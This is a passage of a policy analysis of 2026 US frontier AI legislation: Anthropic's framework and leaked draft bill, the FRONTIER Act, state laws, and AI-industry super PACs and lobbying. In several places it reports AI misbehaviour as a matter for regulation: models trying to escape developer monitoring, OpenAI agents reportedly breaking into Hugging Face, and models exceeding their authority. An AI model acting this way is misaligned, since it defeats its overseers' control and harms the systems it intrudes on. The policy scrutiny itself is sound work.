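A federal law is far from certain. Both bills expire on 3 January 2027 if Congress hasn't passed them, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Most Senate bills need 60 votes, so Democrats would need at least four Republicans. Trump could veto a bill that passed, and overriding him would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. In its March plan, the White House opposed any new AI rulemaking body, and the FRONTIER Act would create a Commerce Department official with power to write rules.

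The developers could have the most influence with Republicans and the White House, who are more likely to listen to them than to safety groups. A company that wants Congress to act could ask Obernolte to accept Trahan's floor, or tell Trahan which ceiling it would accept and what duties it would take on in exchange.

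## Anthropic's 2026 framework and the draft bill it circulated

Anthropic is the only leading developer known to have written its own federal frontier AI bill, so it can't use the common defences of blaming a legislator for the wording or complaining about the legislature. In June 2026 it published a framework describing the law it wanted. By the autumn its representatives were showing congressional offices a draft bill based on the framework, and Politico obtained a copy. The draft required less than the framework had proposed, and it would have displaced state laws that Anthropic had supported.

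### What the framework asked for

Amodei told Newsom in August 2024 that more prescriptive rules could make sense within two or three years. Twenty-two months later, Anthropic (2026) published its Advanced AI Framework, which contains such rules. The company had supported state disclosure laws, but its *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which introduced the framework, argued that "transparency alone is no longer sufficient".

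The rules would apply to companies that train models with more than 10^25 operations and have either AI revenue above $500 million a year or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion. The computing threshold is a tenth of the one in the FRONTIER Act and the state laws. The lower threshold probably wouldn't add many companies, since the financial tests exclude small ones, but it would keep covering large companies if they learned to train dangerous models with less computing.

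A covered company would test its models for four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. It would publish a safety framework and certify each year that it was following it. Every six months it would also publish a report on its overall risk, covering any internal model that was substantially riskier than the ones it sold. It would have 15 days to report a serious incident. A model's deception could count as a serious incident if, outside a test, the model was trying to escape its developer's monitoring and materially raised the risk of catastrophe.

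Within six months of the law's passage, each company would also have to hire an outside evaluator. The evaluator would see the company's best models and unredacted reports, then publish its own view of whether the company had judged the risks correctly. This review is close to the one Altman requested in 2023 and goes further than the compliance audit in Illinois. Anthropic expected some companies to look for a lenient evaluator, so it suggested that the government could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random.

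The framework goes furthest on stopping models. A government agency could act in any of four situations:

1. The company had not completed or published the required reports and evaluations.
2. The evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest.
3. The evaluator had too little time or access.
4. The company or the evaluator had found a significant risk of catastrophe, even with safeguards in place.

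The agency could then seek fines or a ban on releasing further models until the company fixed the problem. In extreme cases it could restrict models already in use. Only the last situation requires anyone to find that a model is dangerous, so a company that withheld information from its evaluator could lose the right to release its next model.

Anthropic also listed ways to limit this power, such as requiring the agency to go to court or forbidding it to act on its own assessment of the risk. The company left these choices to policymakers and said they could start with a lighter approach.

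Anthropic could accept a light federal law, but not as a replacement for state laws. It wrote that Congress should not override those laws without a federal regime that "meets or exceeds the strongest measures proposed in this framework". Even then, it wrote, Congress should override state law only on the specific functions it had taken over, and should leave state lawsuits alone.

### What the draft bill contained

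Politico published the draft on 16 October 2026. An Anthropic spokesperson said the draft represented the framework's proposals, according to *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, a Reuters report carried by CNA.

Under the draft, developers would test their models, publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the Commerce Department. Outside evaluators registered with the department would periodically examine each company and its models. An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have 72 hours after finishing its assessment to tell the department, which could then ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to suspend the model.

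Under the draft bill, the government could block a model only if a disaster was foreseeable and imminent and would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The disaster would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. No other federal department, agency or officer could suspend a model. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* explains that the bill would override state and local rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports.

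| | Anthropic's framework, June 2026 | Anthropic's draft bill, October 2026 | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators | Independent; government should explore licensing them | Register with Commerce and certify themselves | Licensed verifiers for the largest developers |
| Who chooses or pays them | Pooled funding and random assignment suggested | Developer may pay, if the fee doesn't depend on the result | Developer chooses |
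| Warning of imminent danger | No separate deadline | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Grounds for stopping a model | Missing or poor evaluation, or a finding of significant risk | Imminent risk of harm above the threshold | Imminent catastrophic risk |
| Who stops it | Agency, or a court at its request | Federal judge, at Commerce's request | Commerce Secretary, for up to 45 days at first |
| Other federal officials | Not addressed | Barred from suspending a model | Barred from acting on this ground by another route |
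| Updating the rules | Yearly review of who is covered; agency can update guidance | Almost no power to write rules | Commerce writes rules |
| State laws | Displaced only by a federal law as strong as the framework's strongest measures | Displaced on disclosure, audits and incidents; states also barred from suspending models | New duties barred in the same three areas; Trahan's November rewrite lets stricter laws stand |

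### How hard it would be to stop a model

Many critics attacked the harm threshold, which Anthropic took from California law. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a widely read blog on AI, opposed the draft as soon as it leaked. In a second post he argued that the threshold was too high to cover the July attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This is partly wrong, because the threshold concerns harm that a model might foreseeably cause, so the government would not have to wait for 50 deaths. The draft also had a separate duty to report a model that breaks containment and reaches outside systems. But he is probably right that a judge would not have suspended OpenAI's model over the attack.

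Anthropic's draft differs from the FRONTIER Act more in who decides, and how, than in the threshold for action. The FRONTIER Act also sets a high bar, with the bill text from the Office of Rep. Trahan defining an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". But it lets the Commerce Secretary suspend a model first and defend the decision at a hearing afterwards, while Anthropic's draft requires the department to win in court before it can act.

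The bill's court procedure would make it harder for the department to win. Shakeel Hashim (2026) writes in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. This weakens the case for federal regulation, because Washington's expertise is much less of an advantage if a judge must give it no special weight.

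The judge would also have to consider the harm that a suspension would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, who helped sponsor SB 1047 and is now general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, pointed out that the draft did not require the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model running. A judge would hear about that harm anyway, because the department would have to prove it. But even after the department proved that a model might soon kill more than 50 people, the judge would still have to weigh the company's losses, which is hard to defend.

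The draft also dropped the framework's three grounds that didn't depend on proving danger. This matters because the department would get most of its information about a model from the evaluator. Charlie Bullock, of the think tank the Institute for Law & AI, expected that evaluators who needed no licence would compete by offering "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". A company could choose a lenient evaluator, leaving the department with little evidence to take to court.

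Bullock also defended the draft, calling it "pretty reasonable" and crediting Anthropic with going further than other developers. He liked that evaluators would work continuously and have better access to information than under the FRONTIER Act, though he thought the access clause had constitutional problems. Hashim, a harsher critic, praised the draft's provisions on security and automated AI research.

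Bullock also suggested that the emergency power may be weak because a president who disliked an AI company could easily abuse the power to suspend its models or rewrite its rules. Anthropic has reason to worry about this, since the Trump administration banned it from the Pentagon in February 2026 and in June forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks.

Fear of abuse is a good reason to involve a judge, and the FRONTIER Act also restricts what other officials can do. But that fear doesn't explain why evaluators could certify themselves, or why the judge would have to weigh harm to the developer. Mowshowitz wrote that Anthropic seemed more afraid that the government would enforce rules against Anthropic than that it would be unable to enforce rules against everyone. The evidence supports a milder claim, that Anthropic protected itself from a hostile administration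 and accepted weaker government control over its competitors in exchange.

### Anthropic's own condition for overriding the states

Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act in New York's Assembly, quoted the framework's condition on state laws and argued that the draft failed it. He wrote that, by the standard Anthropic set in June, the draft should not have displaced any state law.

He was right. The condition refers to the framework's strongest measures, and the draft left out several of them, including the power to act against a company whose evaluation was missing or inadequate. The framework also listed milder options, including going to court, so Anthropic could say that the draft adopted one of them. But the framework offered those options as a way to start regulating and did not say that Congress could override state laws in return for them.

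Bores also wrote that the draft was weaker than some existing state laws, citing reporting deadlines as one example. New York and Illinois require most incident reports within 72 hours, while the framework allows 15 days. Anthropic's draft had a 72-hour deadline, but it applied to an evaluator's warning about imminent danger, not to a company's incident report.

The draft went beyond disclosure, audits and incidents. Calvin read one clause as stopping states from enforcing laws or court orders that suspend an AI model to prevent a catastrophe. He concluded that the draft would make it harder to get a court order restricting a frontier model than it is under existing law. Eight states suing OpenAI have asked a court to halt its testing of advanced models until it has adequate safeguards. On Calvin's reading, the draft could have stopped a state court from granting that request on catastrophic-risk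 grounds.

The draft would have displaced the state laws and left only Congress able to strengthen the rules. Hashim thought this was indefensible for Anthropic, whose co-founder Jack Clark had recently said that AI systems might fully take over their own improvement the following year. The framework had at least asked an agency to review annually which companies it covered.

The Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan called the draft "astonishingly bad". That is too strong, because the draft would have required developers to test models, report incidents and admit outside evaluators. But it offered too little in return for giving up the state laws, for reasons Anthropic had already explained in June.

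### The reply

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered the critics within days in a statement that Mowshowitz's second post reproduces. He said that the draft translated the framework into legislative language, that Anthropic had shared it with a few congressional offices at their request, and that it did not include everything the company wanted. He added that some members of Congress would not pass an AI law unless it constrained regulation at the state or federal level.

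This is a reasonable account of how lobbying works, but it confirms the critics' main point. Anthropic said publicly that it would not accept preemption without a very strong federal law, then privately offered preemption with a weaker one to get a bill through. Mowshowitz added that the timing made the concession unnecessary, because the FRONTIER Act was already a compromise and the summer's incidents had since strengthened the case for regulation.

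Cimino gave ground on most of the specific complaints:

- **State laws.** Anthropic would revise the wording to match its framework and make clear that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a company's capacity to shut down a model.
- **Blocking.** The burden of proof could not be "so high that the power never gets used when it's needed", though he defended a meaningful standard in court.
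- **The harm threshold.** It was probably time to reconsider it.
- **Evaluators.** Anthropic would soon propose requirements for them and was still working on how to stop companies from shopping for a lenient one.

He also noted that a judge could halt a company's internal use of a model, not just its public release. Mowshowitz accepted that this was a big improvement.

Cimino compared the blocking power with the way the government handles urgent workplace hazards. Mowshowitz replied that even in those cases the government can get a temporary court order without notifying the employer first. He also rejected the comparison because losing control of an AI system might be impossible to undo.

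On 20 October, Stanciuc reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) that Anthropic had promised lawmakers a rewrite. Two weeks later, the law firm Baker Botts still described the October terms in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) and called the text an early, private draft. Anthropic does not appear to have published a revised version by early December.

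### Massachusetts

Anthropic's record on state bills is better. In 2026 the Massachusetts Senate passed a proposal that would make large developers hire independent evaluators to assess catastrophic risks every four months, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*. Anthropic's own framework sets a six-month interval for its risk reports.

Cesar Fernandez, who runs Anthropic's state and local government relations, wrote that the Senate's version "raises the bar on AI safety while ensuring that innovation is able to continue". PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* also lists Encode and another safety group, Secure AI Project, as supporters. Anthropic supported this version before negotiators from the two chambers had agreed on a final text, so it risked having to comply with whatever they agreed on.

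OpenAI objected to the Massachusetts language but didn't oppose regulation outright. It told lawmakers to consider a requirement like the one in Illinois, which would have kept the states aligned, as its reverse federalism recommends. But Illinois's audit covers only compliance, while Massachusetts would have outsiders judge the risk from the models themselves. Altman asked the Senate for that kind of judgment in 2023, so OpenAI used harmonization to argue for less than its chief executive had once requested. It may have objected mainly to three evaluations a year, but it could have proposed fewer.

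### Two proposals to California

On 18 September 2026 Newsom signed an executive order, N-9-26, telling state agencies to recommend further safety measures for the most powerful AI systems. The order put no new duties on developers. Anthropic responded on 15 October, the day before Politico published Anthropic's draft federal bill, and OpenAI responded on 20 October. The Russian-language article *Anthropic и OpenAI предложили разные способы остановки опасных ИИ* compares their submissions.

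Anthropic proposed letting the state attorney general ask a court to suspend a model's release, internal use or further development if an independent review confirmed a risk of catastrophic harm. In July 2024, it had asked legislators to allow enforcement of SB 1047 before any harm occurred only in cases such as a missing safety plan or an imminent danger of catastrophe. Anthropic appeared willing to give California more power to act early than it had been two years before.

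The submission is harder to reconcile with the federal draft. Anthropic was asking California for a power to suspend models while showing Congress a bill that, as Calvin read it, would have taken that power away from every state. These positions are consistent only if Anthropic saw the state power as a temporary measure until Congress acted. Fernandez had said after the June suspension that the federal government should have the right to block models, though he called it an evolving conversation. Cimino's promised revision would protect state rules on a company's capacity to shut a model down, which is not the same as a state's power to order a shutdown.

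Anthropic also asked for stronger evaluators in California. It wanted the state to run a common fund to pay them, so that no evaluator depended on the company it was judging. Its federal draft, however, let developers pay evaluators directly.

OpenAI proposed requiring developers to build emergency shutdown mechanisms and use them when a serious threat arose. It argued that no single switch could work for every system. Depending on the case, a developer might stop training, isolate an agent, cut off its access to tools or the network, or suspend a service. OpenAI wanted to divide the duty among developers, cloud providers and the businesses that use the models, according to what each controls. It noted that a developer can't always switch off copies of an open-weight model running on other people's computers.

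In 2024, OpenAI opposed SB 1047, which included a duty to be able to shut down a model. In October 2026, OpenAI suggested a stronger version of that duty to the same governor, another large change in its position.

The weakness in OpenAI's proposal is that the developer would usually decide whether a threat was serious enough to act on. A company that doubted the danger, or feared losing customers, might not act, and the state could penalise it only afterwards. Anthropic's proposal covers developers that are unwilling to act, but it depends on a court moving quickly. California could adopt both, since a judge's order to stop a model would do little if the company had no way to stop it. Anthropic also suggested "circuit breakers" that could isolate a problem in one agent, one customer's service or a whole model.

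Both companies wanted developers to report more incidents, including cases where a model gets around its restrictions or exceeds its authority. OpenAI also accepted independent technical evaluations alongside yearly compliance audits, which narrows its disagreement with Anthropic over the Massachusetts proposal. OpenAI would require those evaluations when serious risks arose, while the Massachusetts proposal would set a fixed schedule. Neither company gave up much by writing to Newsom, because no bill was before the legislature. If a legislator introduces a bill with these duties in 2027, each company's response will show how serious it was about its proposal.

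### Amodei's principles for a federal law

On 30 November, Amodei set out five principles for AI legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) lists them as risk assessments, testing and auditing, auditors with the same access as employees, speed limits on AI systems that improve other AI systems, and pacing the whole frontier. The speed limit would make a developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help build its successors.

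These principles would fix much of what critics disliked in the October draft. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek summary of the essay, reports that government bodies or licensed third parties would do the testing. The rules could block training as well as release if a model's abilities passed certain limits without safeguards improving to match. Federal law would set a minimum standard, and companies would remain liable for harm they cause even if they followed the new rules.

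Amodei switched to supporting a federal floor four weeks after Democrats, who mostly resist preemption, won both chambers of Congress. Trahan had already rewritten her bill to let stricter state laws stand. A sceptic could fairly say that Amodei gave up a ceiling once Anthropic was unlikely to get one. But Cimino had promised before the election to revise the preemption clause, and the speed limit and the limits on training would restrict Anthropic's own work.

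Anthropic has also accepted some delays before any law requires them. Less than two weeks after its shares began trading on the Nasdaq, it postponed the main training of its next model from November to January. It plans to try a 14-day wait before using a new model in its own AI research. That wait is much shorter than the one Amodei wants the law to require, but Anthropic would lose ground to competitors that don't wait.

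Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas who wants to ban AI too powerful for humans to control, as saying, "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better." Legislators could compare the October draft with a bill line by line, but they can't yet do that with the principles, which Amodei called an early outline.

Anthropic's part in other federal bills is also unclear. In July Newsquawk, a financial news service, relayed a Punchbowl report that Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar had been close to proposing a bill on advanced AI when disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold. The claim came from unnamed sources. Whether it counts against Anthropic or in its favour depends on whether the company wanted a weaker or a stronger bill.

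Amodei asked Congress to pass the Match Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the Chip Security Act, and to attach them to the annual defense bill. All three would tighten controls on exports of chips or chipmaking equipment. They would hold back Chinese competitors but would not require Anthropic to test its models. He does not appear to have endorsed the FRONTIER Act, although its licensed verifiers and Trahan's proposed floor would give him much of what he asked for.

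## Trade associations and political committees

The letters, testimony and draft bills covered so far carried the companies' own names, but AI companies and their executives also pay trade associations and political committees, which sometimes oppose rules that the company says it wants. The company can then reply, often truthfully, that it never opposed the rule. That reply is less convincing if the company has close ties to the group or never objected to what the group did.

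### How a trade association takes a position

In 2024 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all belonged to TechNet, while CCIA lobbies for Google, Meta, Amazon and Apple. An association's staff and a committee of its members usually settle its positions in private. Neither TechNet nor CCIA appears to publish which members asked for a letter or objected to one. Chamber of Progress has told legislators that the companies funding it have no vote or veto over its positions, but a group that depends on a few large funders still has reason not to annoy them.

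This arrangement makes associations more likely to oppose bills. Suppose four of an association's ten members would accept a bill that requires audits. The other six will push hard for a letter against it, and the four lose little by letting it go out, because nobody outside will know they disagreed. An association's letter is therefore poor evidence of what any one member thinks. Transformer gave the same caveat in 2024, when it counted seven large AI companies that either lobbied against SB 1047 themselves or belonged to a group that did.

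Anthropic, one of the seven, negotiated amendments to SB 1047 and then told Newsom that the bill's benefits likely outweighed its costs, while TechNet opposed it. Anthropic's own letters are better evidence of its views than TechNet's opposition. But Anthropic doesn't appear to have publicly disowned TechNet's position, so its dues helped pay for lobbying against a bill it thought would probably do more good than harm. A member that disagrees strongly enough can leave, as Apple left the U.S. Chamber of Commerce in 2009 over climate policy.

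More often the member says nothing and only the association takes a position. CCIA opposed Connecticut's broad AI bill, SB 5, at a committee hearing in March 2026 and asked the governor to veto it in May, Broadband Breakfast reports. The governor signed it. Because the veto request came from CCIA, an outsider can't tell whether Google, Meta or some other member wanted it. The same is true in Congress, where CCIA argues for preemption while Google and Meta have no known position on the FRONTIER Act. Staying silent keeps a company from contradicting itself, which is part of what it pays dues for. Google and Meta did sign the White House accord in September, which calls for an external auditor. If CCIA opposes mandatory audits in the next Congress, both companies will face questions about how its position fits with the accord they signed.

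### Leading the Future

Leading the Future is a super PAC, a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums to influence elections but may not coordinate that spending with candidates. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a tracker that draws on federal filings, describes the super PAC as a copy of the cryptocurrency industry's Fairshake network, with which it shares a strategist. The super PAC passes money to Think Big, which backs Democrats, and American Mission, which backs Republicans. Building the Future, which joined the network later, began running ads for supporters of data centres in October 2026. The network also includes Build American AI, a nonprofit that runs issue ads and doesn't have to disclose its donors.

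When it launched its first ads, Leading the Future (2025) said it would support candidates who advance "a smart, clear, and consistent national regulatory framework for AI". It also opposes rules that "unduly constrain or delay AI development", according to Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026). Build American AI ran a $10 million campaign in autumn 2025 for a federal law that would preempt state laws.

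Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna each gave Leading the Future $12.5 million on 12 September 2025, according to its *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026), filed with the Federal Election Commission (FEC). The report also lists $25 million from Andreessen Horowitz, then lists the same money again as $12.5 million from each of the firm's two founders, so a reader could count it twice by mistake. The founders gave another $25 million in February 2026.

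### Public First Action

Former members of Congress Brad Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Republican, set up Public First in late 2025 to counter Leading the Future. Public First's parent, Public First Action, is the same legal type of nonprofit as Build American AI. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) links Public First Action to three super PACs, including one for Republicans and one for Democrats.

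In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced a gift of $20 million to Public First Action, and said the group would oppose preemption "unless Congress enacts stronger safeguards". Anthropic gave another $20 million in July, when it wrote that both gifts were exclusively for public education and policy work and "cannot be used to influence the election of any candidate". Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) had reported the first gift differently, describing the recipient as a group backing congressional candidates.

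The restriction limits how Anthropic's money is used but has less effect on what the group can do. By September, Public First Action had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. If Anthropic's half pays for all the education work, the group can spend the other half on elections.

Anthropic's CEO and employees also gave money that can be spent on elections. Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* that Amodei personally donated $1 million to a pro-regulation super PAC. Employees gave another $2.15 million in one quarter, according to Hindustan Times' *Why Anthropic doubled its AI policy funding to $40 million*. In April the company formed AnthroPAC, a conventional political action committee that distributes voluntary contributions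 of up to $5,000 a year from each employee.

### Checking the sums

| Money | Amount reported | What the records show |
|---|---|---|
| Brockmans to Leading the Future | $50 million pledged | FEC filing: $25 million, September 2025 |
| Andreessen Horowitz and its founders to Leading the Future | $50 million | FEC filings: $25 million in August 2025, $25 million in February 2026 |
| Leading the Future's whole network, second half of 2025 | $125 million, by its own count | FEC filing: $50.3 million received by the lead committee |
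| Anthropic to Public First Action | $40 million | Anthropic's own announcements; the group need not name donors |

The $125 million total, which NOTUS attributed to the committee, also covers its affiliated nonprofits, whose funds outsiders can't check. It probably includes pledges as well as money received. The Brockmans had committed $50 million, according to the Brennan Center, but the second half never arrived. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) shows that the lead committee had received $75.5 million by the end of March 2026, and later trackers show little more. Yet news reports were still using the $125 million figure in September.

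After the election, *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning*, by Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, gave a different $50 million figure for the Brockmans, which was the amount the couple spent on the midterms, mainly on Republican campaigns. Only half of that went to Leading the Future.

Public First's numbers are harder to reconcile. It says it spent more than $63 million promoting candidates who share its aims. If none of that came from Anthropic, other donors must have supplied it all, but they had given Public First Action only about $40 million by September. They may have given more in the autumn or donated directly to the super PACs, or the $63 million may include issue advertising.

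### The campaign against Alex Bores

In November 2025 Leading the Future named its first target, Alex Bores, the RAISE Act's sponsor, who was running for Congress in Manhattan. *November 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and Lennett, 2025) quotes the group calling his bill an example of the "patchwork, uninformed, and bureaucratic state laws" that would help China. The first television ad accused him of empowering "dysfunctional bureaucrats" and claimed that groups funded by Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of a cryptocurrency exchange, were backing him. Popular Information's *The AI industry’s $100 million play to influence the 2026 elections* found the claim about Bankman-Fried inaccurate. Bores had received donations from people in the effective altruism movement, some of whose organisations Bankman-Fried had funded before his arrest.

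Think Big spent about $8.2 million against Bores, who lost the Democratic primary in June 2026 and blamed AI "oligarchs". The money doesn't explain his defeat very well, because Public First spent $15 million on his behalf, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, nearly twice what Think Big spent against him.

Around the same time, Leading the Future endorsed the RAISE Act. The switch is defensible, because the group had complained of a patchwork of state laws, and New York had by then amended the act to match California's law more closely. But the endorsement is hard to reconcile with the $8 million the group spent against the act's sponsor, Bores. The most likely explanation is that the group expected him to push in Congress for something closer to his stricter original bill.

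Andreessen Horowitz ended up funding both sides of the debate over this law. It also backs the American Innovators Network, which opposed the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315.

### The November results

Leading the Future backed 48 candidates for Congress, and 41 of them had won when NDTV Profit published its count, with two races still uncalled. Ten of Public First's 17 candidates won. Leading the Future's higher win rate doesn't show that voters preferred its position, since the group spread its money widely and many of its candidates were in safe seats or had little record on AI.

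According to Citation Needed, the network spent $37.3 million directly for or against candidates in 50 races. NDTV Profit gives a total of at least $54 million, which probably includes running costs and state races. About $5 million went to Darline Graham, a Republican senator who lost in South Carolina, which Trump had carried by 18 points.

The money didn't reliably win candidates' agreement either. The group spent more than $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, Florida's governor-elect, who then came out for state AI rules that its funders oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the group's top beneficiaries, called for "federal guardrails". Such spending may still help a group get heard by politicians, which is more useful for stopping a bill than for passing one, because a bill can fail in either chamber or at the president's desk.

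Public First helped elect Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's AI Act, and Scott Wiener. Its network sent $3 million to a committee backing Wiener, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*. Two years earlier, Anthropic had declined to endorse Wiener's bill.

### Does Leading the Future act for OpenAI?

Meta is the easiest company to link to a political committee's positions, because it launched its own super PACs in 2025. *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025) reports that one of them, the American Technology Excellence Project, aims partly to counter state efforts to regulate AI.

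OpenAI says that it is separate from Leading the Future. In *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (1 June 2026), it wrote that it had given nothing to any super PAC or candidate, and that the Brockmans had acted in a personal capacity. It also said that it did not direct Leading the Future "or have visibility into their operations", and that no outside political group represented its views.

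The FEC filing supports OpenAI's account of the money, since it names the Brockmans and not the company, but it can't show who influences the group. Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* found closer links than OpenAI's post suggests. Lehane, OpenAI's global affairs chief, advised on setting up the network. People in AI policy circles think he also picked Josh Vlasto, one of its two leaders, and neither OpenAI nor the group denied this when asked. In May, Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI, texted Transformer that OpenAI was one of his four funders, and later that "the corporate funders all have a say".

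Leading the Future replied that neither it nor any affiliate had ever received money from OpenAI, and that Vlasto and his co-leader, Zac Moffatt, made all the decisions. OpenAI added that the Brockmans had not donated to Build American AI and that Lehane had no current involvement. These statements could all be true. Leamer may have used "OpenAI" as shorthand for Brockman, and he also said that Leading the Future pays for his group, so the Brockmans' money could have reached it indirectly. But if the head of an affiliate thought OpenAI was a funder with a say in decisions, legislators could easily have thought so too.

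Brockman's position makes it harder to accept the defence that his donations were personal. As OpenAI's president, he signed the White House accord on its behalf, and legislators can't be expected to treat him as the company's representative there and as a private citizen in campaign filings. OpenAI's staff didn't fully accept the distinction. They pressed Lehane about the group at a tense meeting in May, and some gave to the other side, Inc. (2026) reported. After Bores lost, the Brockmans backed out of giving their second $25 million amid protests from employees. That counts somewhat in OpenAI's favour, since its staff were able to change what its president did with his money, but it also suggests that the gift was never entirely separate from his job.

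OpenAI and the group disagree, at least on paper. In the spring OpenAI dropped its support for an Illinois bill that would have shielded AI companies from liability and endorsed the much stronger SB 315. Because that endorsement came before the governor signed SB 315, it is better evidence of OpenAI's sincerity than Lehane's praise for the law in July. Build American AI also endorsed SB 315, but only after the legislature had passed it. By September OpenAI was asking California to toughen a law it had once fought, while the network kept spending to elect supporters of a national framework that would override state rules. Stan (2026) compares the two positions in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*.

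This divergence could mean that the group is independent of OpenAI, or that OpenAI benefits whichever side wins. OpenAI's criticism so far doesn't help settle which, because it has been about tactics. Its June post condemned astroturfing (faking grassroots support), and days later Build American AI admitted that one of its vendors had run anonymous accounts on X. OpenAI has not publicly objected to the group's choice of candidates. If it had said publicly that it wanted Bores's opponents to stop using its president's money, that would have been much stronger evidence of independence.

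### The national framework reply

Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, defended the group by telling Reuters that it wants "a strong, responsible national regulatory AI framework". Brockman similarly wrote in 2025 that being pro-AI "does not mean being anti-regulation". These statements rule out the claim that the group opposes every federal law. But they leave open what a developer would have to do under the law the group wants, and whether Congress could preempt the states without imposing any duties. Leamer would accept preemption even without new federal consumer protections, which is hard to reconcile with a "strong" framework.

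The candidates Leading the Future backs give some idea of what it will accept. Andy Barr, whom it backed for the Senate in Kentucky, supports blocking state AI laws. Julia Letlow in Louisiana and Amanda McKinney in Washington state both oppose "heavy-handed" regulation. None of these positions rules out a testing requirement. The group's response when the FRONTIER Act's sponsors reintroduce the bill in 2027 will be better evidence. Its reply will have been honest if it supports a bill with audits and an emergency power to suspend models, but Bores and its other critics will have been right if it asks only for the preemption clause.

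Anthropic itself gave the $40 million, so it can't say the donation was made in a personal capacity. The group it funds was publicly taking a firmer line on preemption than Anthropic was in private, because Anthropic's October draft bill would have displaced state laws. Critics who look only for companies funding opponents of regulation would miss this difference. Anthropic could argue that its draft met the group's condition of stronger federal safeguards, but not the condition in its own June framework.

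### Lobbying reports

Federal law requires companies to report quarterly what they spend lobbying Congress and the executive branch. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic reported $3.53 million and OpenAI $2.22 million, according to PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026). For July to September, they reported $2.11 million and $1.53 million, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). Their nine-month totals were $5.64 million and $3.75 million. Anthropic spent about $3.1 million in all of 2025, according to Quartz (2026). Google regularly spends more than $3 million a quarter, but it lobbies on many subjects besides AI.

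These sums are much smaller than the political donations. The Brockmans' $25 million is more than six times what OpenAI spent on federal lobbying in those nine months, and Anthropic's $40 million is about seven times its own lobbying spending. Judging the companies' influence by their lobbying reports alone would therefore leave out most of the money.

The reports also leave out lobbying in the states, where legislators have passed the frontier laws. OpenAI and Anthropic both use an accounting method that counts only federal lobbying. In California, companies that employ lobbyists separately report their payments and the bills they worked on to the secretary of state. They don't have to disclose which side they took, so a company's letters are still the only record of its reasons.

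The federal reports have the same gap, since they name the bills and subjects a company discussed but not what it asked for (Exame, *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA*, 2026). OpenAI listed safety oversight of AI among its subjects for July to September. It would have filed the same entry whether it had asked for a stronger CAISI, a weaker one, or a deadline that lets developers release a model if CAISI misses it. Anthropic listed the AI Overwatch Act, and readers can infer its position because Amodei publicly asked Congress to pass the bill.

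Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI Action, told reporters in October that all the money was on the side of no regulation. The lobbying reports can't support that claim, and Anthropic, which outspent OpenAI, has publicly asked for binding rules. The reports also can't show whether Anthropic's lobbyists asked for the same things in private. The public saw Anthropic's draft bill only because someone gave Politico a copy.

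## Why companies ask for rules and resist bills

A company that calls for AI regulation and then opposes a bill may be insincere, but other explanations also fit much of the record. The best evidence for choosing between them comes from cases where a company changed its position, because the explanations differ on what would cause a change. Most of that evidence concerns OpenAI, because it changed its stance on state laws several times in 2026.

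### Five explanations

Critics think the calls are *cheap talk*, game theory's term for statements a speaker can make without sacrificing anything, whether or not they are true. If they are right, companies can be expected to keep their calls vague, prefer voluntary promises to binding law, and endorse a bill only when their endorsement can no longer affect the outcome. In December, more than two months after all five leading American developers signed the voluntary White House accord, AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) still found it unclear how much oversight the companies would accept.

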